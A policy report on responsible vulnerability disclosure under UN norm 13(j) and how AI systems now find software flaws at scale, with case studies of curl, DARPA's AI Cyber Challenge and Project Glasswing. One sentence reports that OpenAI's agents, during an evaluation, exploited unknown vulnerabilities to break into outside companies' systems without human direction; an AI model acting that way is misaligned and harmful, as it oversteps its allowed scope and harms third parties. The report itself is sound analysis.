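# Responsible vulnerability reporting when AI finds software flaws at machine scale

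## How software flaws are reported, and what the UN norm asks of states

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in software or hardware that an attacker could use to break its security. A bug that makes a program use one person's password on behalf of another is a vulnerability, but one that makes it print the wrong date is not. Since the late 1980s, security researchers, software makers and public agencies have developed a routine for reporting flaws to the people who can repair them. In 2015 the member states of the United Nations endorsed a voluntary norm supporting that routine, under which states should encourage responsible reporting and share information on remedies. Diplomats cite it by its paragraph number, as norm 13(j).

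The routine developed around people who found flaws one at a time. AI systems now find flaws in ordinary software faster than many of the people responsible for it can repair them. This strains every task the norm relies on: finding a flaw, checking it, reporting it, setting a deadline, repairing it and sharing the remedy. A minor flaw from the summer of 2026 illustrates how these tasks fit together.

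### One flaw, from discovery to installation

curl is a free, open-source program that transfers data to and from web addresses. It can look up passwords in a file named .netrc, which holds user names and passwords for different servers. From version 8.11.1 to version 8.20.0 the lookup could go wrong. If someone gave curl an address that contained a user name but no password, and the file had no entry for that name, curl could pick up the password of a different user on the same server and use that instead. OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8926* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, credits Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research with the discovery and Stefan Eissing with the repair.

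At first, Rogers had a finding, meaning a possible vulnerability that nobody has yet confirmed. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) is a handbook for people in this position, published by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. It treats whether to start the disclosure process at all as the first decision, and lists some ordinary reasons for doing nothing: the finder is busy, the code is someone else's problem, or the product has reached the end of its life. For those who go on, the guide divides the work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

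The report on the password mix-up reached curl through HackerOne, a website where only a few trusted members of the project can read the reports. This is the usual first step in coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes details only after a fix or an agreed period. The maintainer is the person or team responsible for a piece of software, often unpaid in open-source projects. A company in that role is called a vendor. The embargo is the period in which those involved keep a reported vulnerability from the public.

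The next step is triage, which means checking whether a finding is real, how serious it is and how urgently it needs repair. Under curl's published policy, someone on the security team first replies to acknowledge that a human has seen the report. The team then investigates and either accepts the report or explains why it doesn't. The policy excludes some apparent flaws, such as small memory leaks, most crashes that a malicious server can provoke, and problems that arise only when another program uses curl in ways its documentation rules out.

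An accepted flaw gets one of four grades, from low to critical, based on how hard it would be to build an exploit (a working way to attack through the vulnerability) and how much harm the exploit could do. A critical flaw lets a remote attacker with no account take over a system in a common configuration. The password mix-up was rated low, understandably, since it requires a .netrc file, a name in the address, a missing entry for that name and a second user on the same server.

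The grade also determines whether a flaw is fixed in secret. curl's developers fix high and critical flaws in a private copy of the code that only the reporter and the security team can open. For low and medium ones, curl asks the reporter to move the matter to its public issue tracker, where anyone can take part, so many of its flaws are handled without an embargo. Presumably the project's members have concluded that when an attack is unlikely, secrecy burdens a small team more than it protects users.

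Alongside the repair, the team writes an advisory that describes the problem, lists the affected versions, explains what users can do and credits those who deserve it. It also assigns a CVE record, an entry in the international catalogue that gives each published vulnerability its own identifier. This flaw became CVE-2026-8926. The advisory came out on 24 June 2026, and version 8.21.0 was the first without the flaw. OSV added fingerprints of the affected functions, which scanning tools can use to find unrepaired copies of the code elsewhere.

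For serious flaws, curl warns Linux distributors, the organisations that package programs like curl into complete operating systems, no more than seven days before the release. It uses a mailing list that limits embargoes to seven days. curl publishes the repaired code at most 48 hours before the release, because anyone who reads the changed lines can work out what the flaw is.

Until then, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability with no fix because those responsible for the software do not yet know of it or have not yet repaired it. Publication ends that condition but also gives attackers a description of the flaw, and a remedy (a patch, a workaround or advice that removes or reduces the danger) protects only the people who apply it. CERT/CC therefore treats the release of a patch as a step in the middle of the process.

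The later history of the password mix-up supports this. Red Hat, a large Linux distributor, opened its tracking entry, *Bug 2496760 (CVE-2026-8926)* (2026), on 3 July, nine days after the advisory, and rated the flaw medium where curl had rated it low. The entry's status was still "new" when staff last changed it on 28 September, almost three months later, though this is a master entry and work on individual Red Hat products may have moved faster. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* shows the same gap more clearly for another curl flaw, in which the program keeps using memory it has already released. Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, had repaired its two development branches, but both older releases in the table, bookworm and trixie, remained vulnerable. Anyone running either of those releases has the flawed code even though a repair has existed for some time.

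Ordinary computers are easier to patch than many connected devices. CERT/CC points out that cloud services and app stores can deliver a patch to most customers quickly, but many connected devices need new firmware or even physical replacement, "neither of which can be expected to happen quickly (if at all)".

### Why the maintainer hears first

CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* places real practice between two much simpler rules that finders could follow: tell nobody, ever, or tell everybody everything at once. It cites earlier research at Carnegie Mellon that concluded neither extreme is best for society.

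Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it, which the original finder can't control. Meanwhile, users can't avoid a danger they don't know about. Some vendors still prefer secrecy because a long public list of flaws looks bad. CERT/CC responds that how consistently, fully and promptly a vendor responds to reports is a better guide to its security than the length of that list. A vendor may also repair a flaw but leave it out of the release notes, which is known as a "silent fix". Far fewer users then install the update, because they see no reason to hurry.

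Publishing a flaw immediately puts users at risk until a fix exists. Attackers can start working from the description the same day, while most users can only stop using the product, which has become harder to do. In 2004 CERT/CC caused a controversy when it told people to switch browsers because of a flaw in the most popular one. The equivalent today might be telling them to switch phones or banks.

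Telling the maintainer first and setting a date for publication answers both objections reasonably well. Users get a fix when they learn of the flaw, and the maintainer cannot delay the repair indefinitely. CERT/CC calls this approach a "reasonable balance" of competing interests, but describes disclosure in general as a "wicked problem" with no optimal formula.

Governments have nonetheless taken up coordinated disclosure. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to have a coordinated disclosure policy, and they must comply fully by December 2027. In July 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom issued joint advice for software suppliers, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). CISA is the US civilian cybersecurity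 agency. The US National Security Agency co-wrote the guidance and promoted it in a press release that also describes the agency's mission of gathering foreign signals intelligence (NSA, 2026).

The agreement covers the process but sets no fixed deadlines. The joint guidance suggests that suppliers acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two to three business days. It recommends "reasonable" time frames for repair and publication, and leaves their length to each supplier and its researchers. CISA and its partners also warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because malicious actors may discover the flaw independently and each additional participant makes a leak more likely. Both problems arise when dozens of vendors have built a flawed component into their products, because the repair takes longer and more people have to know about the flaw in the meantime.

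### The text of norm 13(j)

The norm comes from the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Experts from 20 states, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, Pakistan, Brazil and Kenya, met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and reached consensus on the report. Paragraph 13 sets out eleven norms of state behaviour, lettered (a) to (k). In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by the report in resolution 70/237, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015), which it adopted without a vote. People who say that UN member states "agreed" the norm are referring to this adoption, though no government signed or ratified the norm.

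Under norm 13(j), states "should encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities", where ICT stands for information and communications technologies. They should also "share associated information on available remedies to such vulnerabilities". Both are meant "to limit and possibly eliminate potential threats to ICTs and ICT-dependent infrastructure". This is the full norm, and its exact wording affects what a state can claim to have done.

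The United Nations experts offered all eleven norms as recommendations for states to consider, and they used "should" even for the prohibitions, such as the one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure. They added that the norms are not meant to restrict anything that international law otherwise allows. On their account, such norms can reflect what the international community expects and give it a standard by which to assess "the activities and intentions of States". A government that disregards norm 13(j) therefore breaks no law, though others may hold its conduct against it. The experts also accepted that some states, particularly developing countries, might not be able to carry out the norms until they had adequate capacity.

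"Encourage" is a weaker verb than those around it. Under other norms in the list, states should respond to requests for help or refrain from attacking emergency response teams. Here, researchers report flaws and maintainers receive the reports, and the state's part is to make that easier. A published policy, a contact address or a change in the criminal law would all count as encouragement, and arguably a speech would too.

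The experts did not define "responsible reporting". In the security industry the phrase has usually meant something close to coordinated disclosure, but national rules interpret it differently, as examples in HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* show. Since 2016, France has protected reporters who act in good faith and report only to the national cybersecurity agency. A 2021 Lithuanian law requires researchers to stop searching once they find a vulnerability, to refrain from guessing passwords, and to submit their results within 24 hours of starting the search. Switzerland's non-binding framework allows anonymous reports and sets five business days for initial triage and sixty days for the repair. Each of these is a defensible reading of "responsible", but a researcher who followed the Swiss rules could still fall outside the French protection.

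Under the second half of the norm, states themselves should "share" information on remedies, which is the only task the sentence gives them directly. This covers only "available" remedies, so if no patch or workaround exists, a state has nothing to share, and the wording does not commit it to help produce one. The norm also does not specify whether the recipients should be other governments, national response teams, power grid operators or the public at large. Paragraph 16 of the 2015 report deals with information about the vulnerabilities themselves. There, the experts list the voluntary sharing of national views and information on vulnerabilities among measures to build confidence between states. They evidently distinguished between telling others how to protect themselves and telling them what is broken, and included only the former in the norm.

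### What the 2021 report added

Six years later, a second group, with experts from 25 states, revisited the eleven norms and added what it called "an additional layer of understanding". Its guidance on norm 13(j) takes up five paragraphs of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021).

The group first took the norm to mean that it is important for vulnerabilities to get attention "quickly", before malicious actors exploit them. It then explicitly endorsed coordinated disclosure. It wrote that disclosure policies and programmes make the process consistent and can establish regular ways for countries and their emergency response teams to exchange reports and requests for help.

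Paragraph 62 is the most consequential and contains three proposals. States could consider setting up impartial laws, policies and programmes "to guide decision-making" on what to do with vulnerabilities. They could also use these to curb the commercial distribution of vulnerabilities, where misuse may endanger international peace or human rights. Finally, they could consider legal protection for researchers and for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weak points.

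Researchers need legal protection because the steps they take to find a flaw can legally resemble an intrusion. In their 2026 guidance, CISA and its partners note that researchers have faced threats for good-faith work, and they offer sample "safe harbor" wording in which a supplier authorises such research and promises not to pursue legal action over it. The supplier can make that promise only for itself. If a third party sues, the supplier can promise only to make it known that the research was authorised. A statute can protect researchers more broadly, which is one reason for states to provide this protection.

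The proposal on trade addresses finders' incentives. A finder can report a vulnerability or sell it to a broker or government contractor, and reporting often pays nothing; curl, for example, offers no rewards. Limits on the market would reduce the competition from buyers. The experts did not propose a ban, and they did not say which sales a state should curb or whether the limits would cover its own purchases.

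The remaining two paragraphs are about method. States can work with industry on guidance and incentives for reporting and managing vulnerabilities, and on deciding who is responsible for what, which technical details to publish and how to keep sensitive data secure. They can also use existing regional bodies to reach a common understanding. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm J* mentions a confidence-building measure on coordinated disclosure at one such body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

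Paragraphs 62 to 64 are worded more softly than the norm they explain. They use "could consider", "can develop" and "can consider" where the 2015 text uses "should". The strongest wording on exploitation appears under a different norm, 13(i), on supply chain integrity. There the United Nations experts suggested that states consider national measures to prohibit the exploitation of vulnerabilities in ICT products that may compromise systems and networks, including critical infrastructure.

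If one lays the two reports alongside the six phases that CERT/CC describes, the coverage turns out to be uneven.

| Phase | Who acts, according to CERT/CC | Norm 13(j), 2015 | Guidance on the norm, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finder | Nothing | Legal protection for researchers and penetration testers |
| Reporting | Finder and reporter, to vendor or coordinator | Encourage it, if "responsible" | Disclosure policies, guidance, incentives, limits on trade |
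| Validation and prioritisation | Vendor, coordinator | Nothing | Guidance on managing vulnerabilities and on roles |
| Remediation | Vendor, with a coordinator if many parties are involved | Nothing; remedies are "available" or not | A reminder of the importance of speed |
| Public awareness | Finder, reporter, vendor and coordinator | Share information on remedies | Guidance on which technical details to publish |
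| Deployment | The organisations and people who run the software | Nothing | Nothing specific |

States have the most advice on how a finder passes a flaw to a maintainer and the least on the work that follows. The password mix-up in curl was at that later stage for most of the time it was public.

*Vulnerability Disclosure* (2024), a policy paper by Sven Herpig for the European think tank Interface, proposes sixteen measures in three tiers to close the gap between the norm's "abstract formulation" and practice. The baseline tier consists of a national contact point and coordinator, a disclosure policy for the government's own systems, legal protection, a push for security contacts and disclosure practices, and guidance and services. A formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws the government holds comes only in the second tier, as something governments "could" do. The sharing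 of mitigations is also in the second tier, which is odd because sharing information on remedies is the one thing the norm asks states to do themselves. The third tier includes support for unmaintained code and limits on the trade in vulnerabilities.

Herpig's ranking is a sensible guide to what most governments can manage first. A small state with no coordinator, for example, has little use for an elaborate review process. The ranking is more debatable as a reading of the norm. The 2021 experts covered researcher protection, government decision-making and trade in a single paragraph, used the same verb for all three, and did not make any of them a precondition for another. A state could complete Herpig's whole first tier and still have no rule for the flaws its own agencies find.

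### What the wording leaves open

The largest gap in the norm is that it doesn't settle whether a state must report flaws it finds itself. On a narrow reading, it need not. The norm asks states to encourage reporting, the 2015 experts said they did not wish to restrict lawful action, and a framework "to guide decision-making" on vulnerabilities makes sense only if more than one decision is permissible. A wider reading starts from the norm's stated purpose of limiting threats. A flaw that an agency keeps secret threatens everyone who runs the software, just as it would if a private researcher kept it secret, and a government that urges openness on researchers while exempting itself is hardly limiting threats. Technology companies have leaned towards the wider reading. After an event with the UN's disarmament research institute, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Operationalizing international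 cybersecurity norms* recommended that government policies on the vulnerabilities they hold start from a presumption of disclosure. The norm's wording better supports the narrow reading, although its purpose supports the wider one, so it is not absurd for governments that keep flaws for their own use to say they comply.

The norm also sets no time limit. The closest the 2021 guidance comes is the words "quickly" and "timely". The Swiss figure of sixty days is a national choice. A state that tolerated a year of silence about a serious flaw would contradict the spirit of the guidance without contradicting any particular sentence in it.

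It is just as unclear who should receive a report. The 2021 experts left states to work out the parties' roles in the reporting process with industry. Under CERT/CC's model, the finder reports to the vendor, or to a coordinator if the vendor is hard to reach. French law protects those who report to a state agency and to nobody else. Both count as reporting, but they give knowledge of an unrepaired flaw to very different parties. It can also be hard to say who the vendor is. Participants at the event described by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord thought the term might well cover car manufacturers and individual researchers, and much modern software consists of components from many sources.

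Neither group of experts considered what happens when reports exceed the capacity to repair. When the 2015 experts wrote about a lack of capacity, they meant states that could not yet implement the norms, and the 2021 guidance assumes throughout that more reporting is an improvement. That is nearly always true of a single report to a well-staffed vendor. But CERT/CC observes that developers probably lack the time to deal with every valid report as it arrives, so someone has to choose which to handle first. The curl project already closes low and medium reports without action if they concern only releases more than three years old, explaining that "we do not have bandwidth to also manage lost causes". It also asks reporters not to paste in long AI-generated explanations, because clear writing reduces the daily load on the people who review submissions. A state that encourages reporting follows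 the first half of the norm, but it may not advance the norm's purpose if every additional report joins a queue.

States have had opportunities to fill these gaps. A working group open to all UN members met from 2021 to 2025, and the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* records its mandate to develop the norms further. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, began substantive work in July 2026. For now, the 2015 text and the 2021 guidance remain the reference points. They make sense together only if four assumptions hold, each of which can be tested.

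1. Discovery is slow. A project can promise that a person will answer every report only if reports arrive at a pace people can match. How many flaws do AI systems find, how serious are those flaws, and what does it cost to find one?

2. A report leads to a fix. For that, the maintainer has to be able to tell a real flaw from a mistaken finding, and then needs the time and skill to repair it. Can maintainers rely on machine-made reports, and do repairs keep up with them?

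3. The secret holds in the meantime. An embargo protects users as long as rediscovery, the independent discovery of the same vulnerability by someone else, is unlikely before the fix is out. How long can an embargo sensibly last if anyone with a similar AI system can search the same code?

4. Remedies reach users. The norm has states share information on remedies, and it counts on the people who run the software to act on that information. Who receives it, who installs the patch, and what happens to users of old releases, or of devices that nobody can update?

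## What AI systems have found, and at what cost

The search for software flaws was partly automated long before language models. The standard method is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program a stream of randomly altered inputs and records those that make it crash. A good fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it further. Google's OSS-Fuzz service prepares more than 1,000 open-source projects for fuzzing. Fuzzing needs no understanding of the code, so it is cheap to run for weeks. But random changes almost never produce a valid spreadsheet or a correctly compressed file, so code that runs only after the program accepts such a file stays untested.

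An AI system can start from the source code instead. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads part of the program and picks out a place that looks wrong, such as a function that doesn't check a length that an outsider can set. To test this suspicion, the system writes a short script that produces an input meant to reach that code, runs the program on it and examines the result, often with a debugger. If nothing happens, it revises the input or drops the idea. If the program crashes, or a detector in the test version reports an illegal memory access, the system saves the input as a proof of vulnerability, which anyone can use to reproduce the flaw. Finally, it writes a report, and newer systems also write a patch.

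A flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program, illustrates the difference. One of its decoders numbers the pieces of each video frame and uses 65,535 as a marker for "no piece here". If a frame has enough pieces, a real one gets that number and the decoder writes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Fuzzers tried the decoder millions of times and missed the flaw, presumably because random changes hardly ever produce a frame with so many pieces. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found it in 2026. The flaw was not critical, and FFmpeg has fixed it.

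### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The most carefully documented test of such systems is a competition that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built programs that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers copied real open-source projects, including curl, and planted flaws in the copies. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that no model could have seen them in training. Planting flaws also let them calculate what share the systems missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software.

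A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two. Late submissions earned less, and a high error rate reduced a team's total. The scoring therefore favoured systems that save maintainers work over systems that produce long lists of flaws. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
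| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found by the way | 1 | 18 |

The one real flaw found in the semifinal was in SQLite3, a widely used database program (DARPA, 2024). The figures for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which corrects an earlier count of 70 planted flaws to 63. It describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified", but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted and about 80% of those found. The totals combine results from seven systems, so they overstate what any one system could do.

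More than half of the planted flaws could be found without AI. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper), Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran plain fuzzing under ideal conditions for 8,906 hours of processor time and found 34 of the 63. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs expected more structured input. The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, including some behind compression or text encodings that a model can work out from the code. The systems failed where an input had to survive several steps of encryption, because the models' small errors accumulated.

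Fifteen of those 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the system a recent change to the code, which narrows the search considerably. So the competition is stronger evidence that AI can check new code than that it can search millions of lines of old code unaided.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the security firm Trail of Bits. Ordinary engineering had a large effect on the ranking. Two of the top three teams stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space.

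DARPA gives the average cost as $152 per task. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides from the award ceremony, defines this as the cost of one success, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on an existing report or a correct grouping of results. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, though the teams were duplicating one another's work. Trail of Bits (2025) puts its own cost at $181 per point, which implies total spending of about $40,000. For someone running a single system, a flaw presumably costs between $152 and $5,000 to find.

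The patching results need more caution than the discovery results. Zhang and colleagues gave two coding agents proofs and crash reports for the planted flaws, and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic tests. Twenty of the 53 such patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, such as by capping how often a loop could run. One gave images the wrong colours at the edges. The two leading teams did better, with 16 to 21% of their patches wrong, but two other teams submitted mostly invalid ones. Seven of the Java flaws went unpatched. In 2025, at least, patches that passed every test still needed review by someone who knew the project.

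The number of real flaws changed as people checked them. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* describes how engineers reproduced 27 candidate issues for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that handled the reports. Some didn't count as vulnerabilities. The Apache POI project, which maintains a library for reading office documents, warns users to expect any type of exception, so under its rules an input that causes one is not a security flaw. Other issues had disappeared because maintainers had already changed the code.

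The rules required finalists to publish their systems as open source, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven systems "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that no longer existed. The published code helped other defenders only after much more engineering. Chin and colleagues built a framework that runs such systems on local machines, moved the winner to it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them high-severity. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took in the framework in April 2026, according to Diecks (2026) in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers have confirmed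 43 of them, according to Woeste.

### From Big Sleep to Project Glasswing

Meanwhile, AI developers were searching real software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review with authors from the US standards institute NIST, traces the record back to 2024, when Google's Big Sleep began to report zero-days. Big Sleep is an agent, a model that plans a task and carries it out with tools. By October 2026 it had made 87 reports, 82 of which had led to fixes. That is a small number for two years' work. *SoK* classes Big Sleep as a curated programme, which sends maintainers a few selected reports instead of everything it finds.

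Later systems found flaws in larger numbers. In mid-2025 an agent from the security company XBOW had 886 closed reports on HackerOne, and the companies that received them judged 72% genuine. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that preceded Mythos Preview, found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code. Anthropic staff or outside researchers validated each one, according to an Axios article that a reader quoted on Understanding AI. The model had standard debuggers and fuzzers but no special instructions.

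Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that Anthropic had not trained the model for security work, and that the skill came from its training in coding, reasoning and acting independently. This matters for any plan to contain the skill, because other developers are training their models to do the same things.

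Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to selected organisations that could repair important software first. Anthropic (2026) called this effort Project Glasswing. The founding partners were the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. By 22 May the project had about 50 partners, and Anthropic planned to add more in cooperation with the US and allied governments.

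At the launch, Anthropic reported "thousands" of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but had not yet said how many had been validated. One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, and could let an attacker crash machines over the network. About 1,000 runs of the model on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and led to three fixes, or a little over $3,000 per fix. These figures exclude the cost of the people who set up the search and checked the results.

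A month later Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Because partners scan their own code, outsiders can't check most of these figures until the fixes are public.

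OpenAI has contributed mainly to repair. Its Defense Factory, a service for partners, finds flaws and writes fixes, and by about September 2026 its users had withdrawn only 0.53% of those fixes, according to Lbath and colleagues. This figure isn't comparable with the much higher error rates from the DARPA competition, because a fix that stays in place may still be incomplete, and only a careful reader or an attacker would notice. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents also discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in outside companies' systems and used them to break in, which no human had planned or directed.

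### Candidates, confirmed flaws and severity

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its May figures show how much the total depends on the stage at which flaws are counted.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that the model reported | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Real, according to the assessors | 1,587 |
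| Real, and high or critical according to the assessors | 1,094 |

Six outside security firms made most of the assessments, and Anthropic made a few. They confirmed 90.6% of the findings they assessed, which is a very good rate for an unattended system. But they rated 493 of the 1,587 real flaws, nearly a third, as less serious than the model had. From these rates, Anthropic projected that almost 3,900 of the 6,202 findings would be confirmed as high or critical flaws, assuming that the unassessed findings resemble the assessed ones.

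A maintainer may also rate a flaw differently from an outside assessor. Both can see what an attacker could do with the code, but the maintainer also knows how people use it. curl's maintainer has seen mostly flaws of low or medium severity among AI reports. A count of "critical" flaws is therefore incomplete without saying who rated them.

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares flaws that AI had probably found with other flaws publicly disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the AI-found flaws would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, against 26% of the others. On Google's own risk scale, 39% of the AI-found flaws were low risk and 58% medium, compared with 69% and 28% of the others. About 3% of each group rated above medium,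 so the AI-found flaws were no more likely to be among the most dangerous.

Even this difference may have more to do with where people aim the tools than with what the tools are good at. Google's researchers think so, because research programmes direct AI agents at infrastructure and at code that guards privileges. Lbath and colleagues compared CVE records that name an AI system as finder with other records from the same organisations, and found that about the same share were rated high or critical. CyberScoop reports an analysis by the firm VulnCheck, which found that AI-found flaws were no more or less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026. However, after an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, Google saw attackers exploiting it within four days of publication.

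AI is the most likely explanation for much of the increase in CVE records in 2026, but nobody can work out the proportion from the catalogue. Google counted 5,045 new records in January and 10,740 in August. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 from January to October, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Six organisations, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, account for two-thirds of the increase. Only 2,290 of the 89,749 records, about 2.5%, name an AI system as the finder. The true share must be higher, because the records have no standard field for naming an AI finder and most name no tool.

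### What Firefox's 271 flaws leave out

While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The CVE catalogue may contain fewer than 271 new records for that release, because Mozilla has long grouped memory-safety bugs that its own developers find, so that one record covers many repairs. If it put 200 of the 271 into two group records and gave each of the others its own, the catalogue would gain 73 records, and the count of repairs would be almost four times the count of records.

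The gap is wider for software that runs only on a provider's servers. Google's researchers point out that cloud providers often repair AI-found flaws in such software without requesting a CVE record. For comparison, 271 separate records would amount to about 12% of all CVE records that named an AI finder in the first ten months of 2026. CVE counts are therefore a poor measure of how much AI finds, and developers' own bug counts don't reliably show how many separate dangers users faced.

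Neither count separates flaws by kind. A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't access. Such bugs suit automatic searches because a crash or a detector confirms them. A design flaw is harder to confirm because the program runs as written, and the mistake is in what the code permits. In curl's password mix-up, for example, curl sent the wrong password without crashing. To recognise such a flaw, a system has to work out what the developers intended.

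The DARPA competition asked for inputs that trigger abnormal behaviour, so it is weak evidence of AI's ability to find design flaws. Flaws found in real software are better evidence. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing fake bank website. The Next Web reports that a criminal group also used an AI model to find a dormant logic error that traditional scanners had treated as correct code. Google discovered the group's exploit and worked with the vendor before the planned mass attack.

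### How far behind the downloadable models are

Project Glasswing gave its partners an advantage only while others lacked a comparable model. A developer can limit who uses a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it.

By late 2026, open-weight models were close behind. GLM 5.3, released in August, was the most capable open-weight model that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had assessed. In Anthropic's comparison on browser-engine flaws, it built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Finding flaws in real software is a separate skill, and the evidence for it comes from another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October, 94.5% of the reports that a published system produced with that model on one company's code proved true. The system therefore raised few false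 alarms, but the figure does not measure how many flaws it missed.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier vary with the method. The US centre placed GLM 5.3 about four months behind the American frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Epoch AI have put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, and Lbath and colleagues, using twelve security benchmarks, at about eight. The lag is longer when measured by documented results on real software, where open-weight models matched the accuracy of human experts almost 14 months after the first AI system did. Lbath and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, since someone may use a model for months before anybody publishes the results.

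Restricted models kept one clear advantage in November 2026, since only they had shown expert accuracy on code that people and fuzzers had already examined for years, which includes much of the software everyone depends on. That advantage may be narrower than it looks, because rival developers were also catching up. Epoch AI notes that, according to some observers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its launch caused no catastrophe.

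A Glasswing partner that received Mythos Preview in April 2026 therefore had about four months before anyone could download a model that built browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview did. If the eight-month estimate is more accurate for security work in general, the partner had until December.

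## Checking machine-made findings and reporting them to maintainers

An early search protects users only if its results reach maintainers in a form they can act on. AI has made searching cheap and report-writing almost free, but someone still has to assess each finding, and if the finder doesn't, the maintainer must. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, quoted an estimate of the cost from the firm Contrast Security in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). According to the firm, an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them took $128,000 worth of labour, about 400 times the price of the scan, before anything was fixed.

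### What the finder can do before sending a report

A finder starts by reproducing the fault. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes what this involves for PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web. Its small security team of volunteers and paid developers wants the smallest script that triggers the problem, the exact version, the operating system and the build settings. A crash on one unusual build reveals little about the PHP that most people run. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes a stricter test with up to three runs. The fault must appear in the vulnerable version, be absent in a matched harmless case, and disappear in the repaired version if there is one. The harmless case guards against mistaking a crash that would have happened anyway for evidence of the fault.

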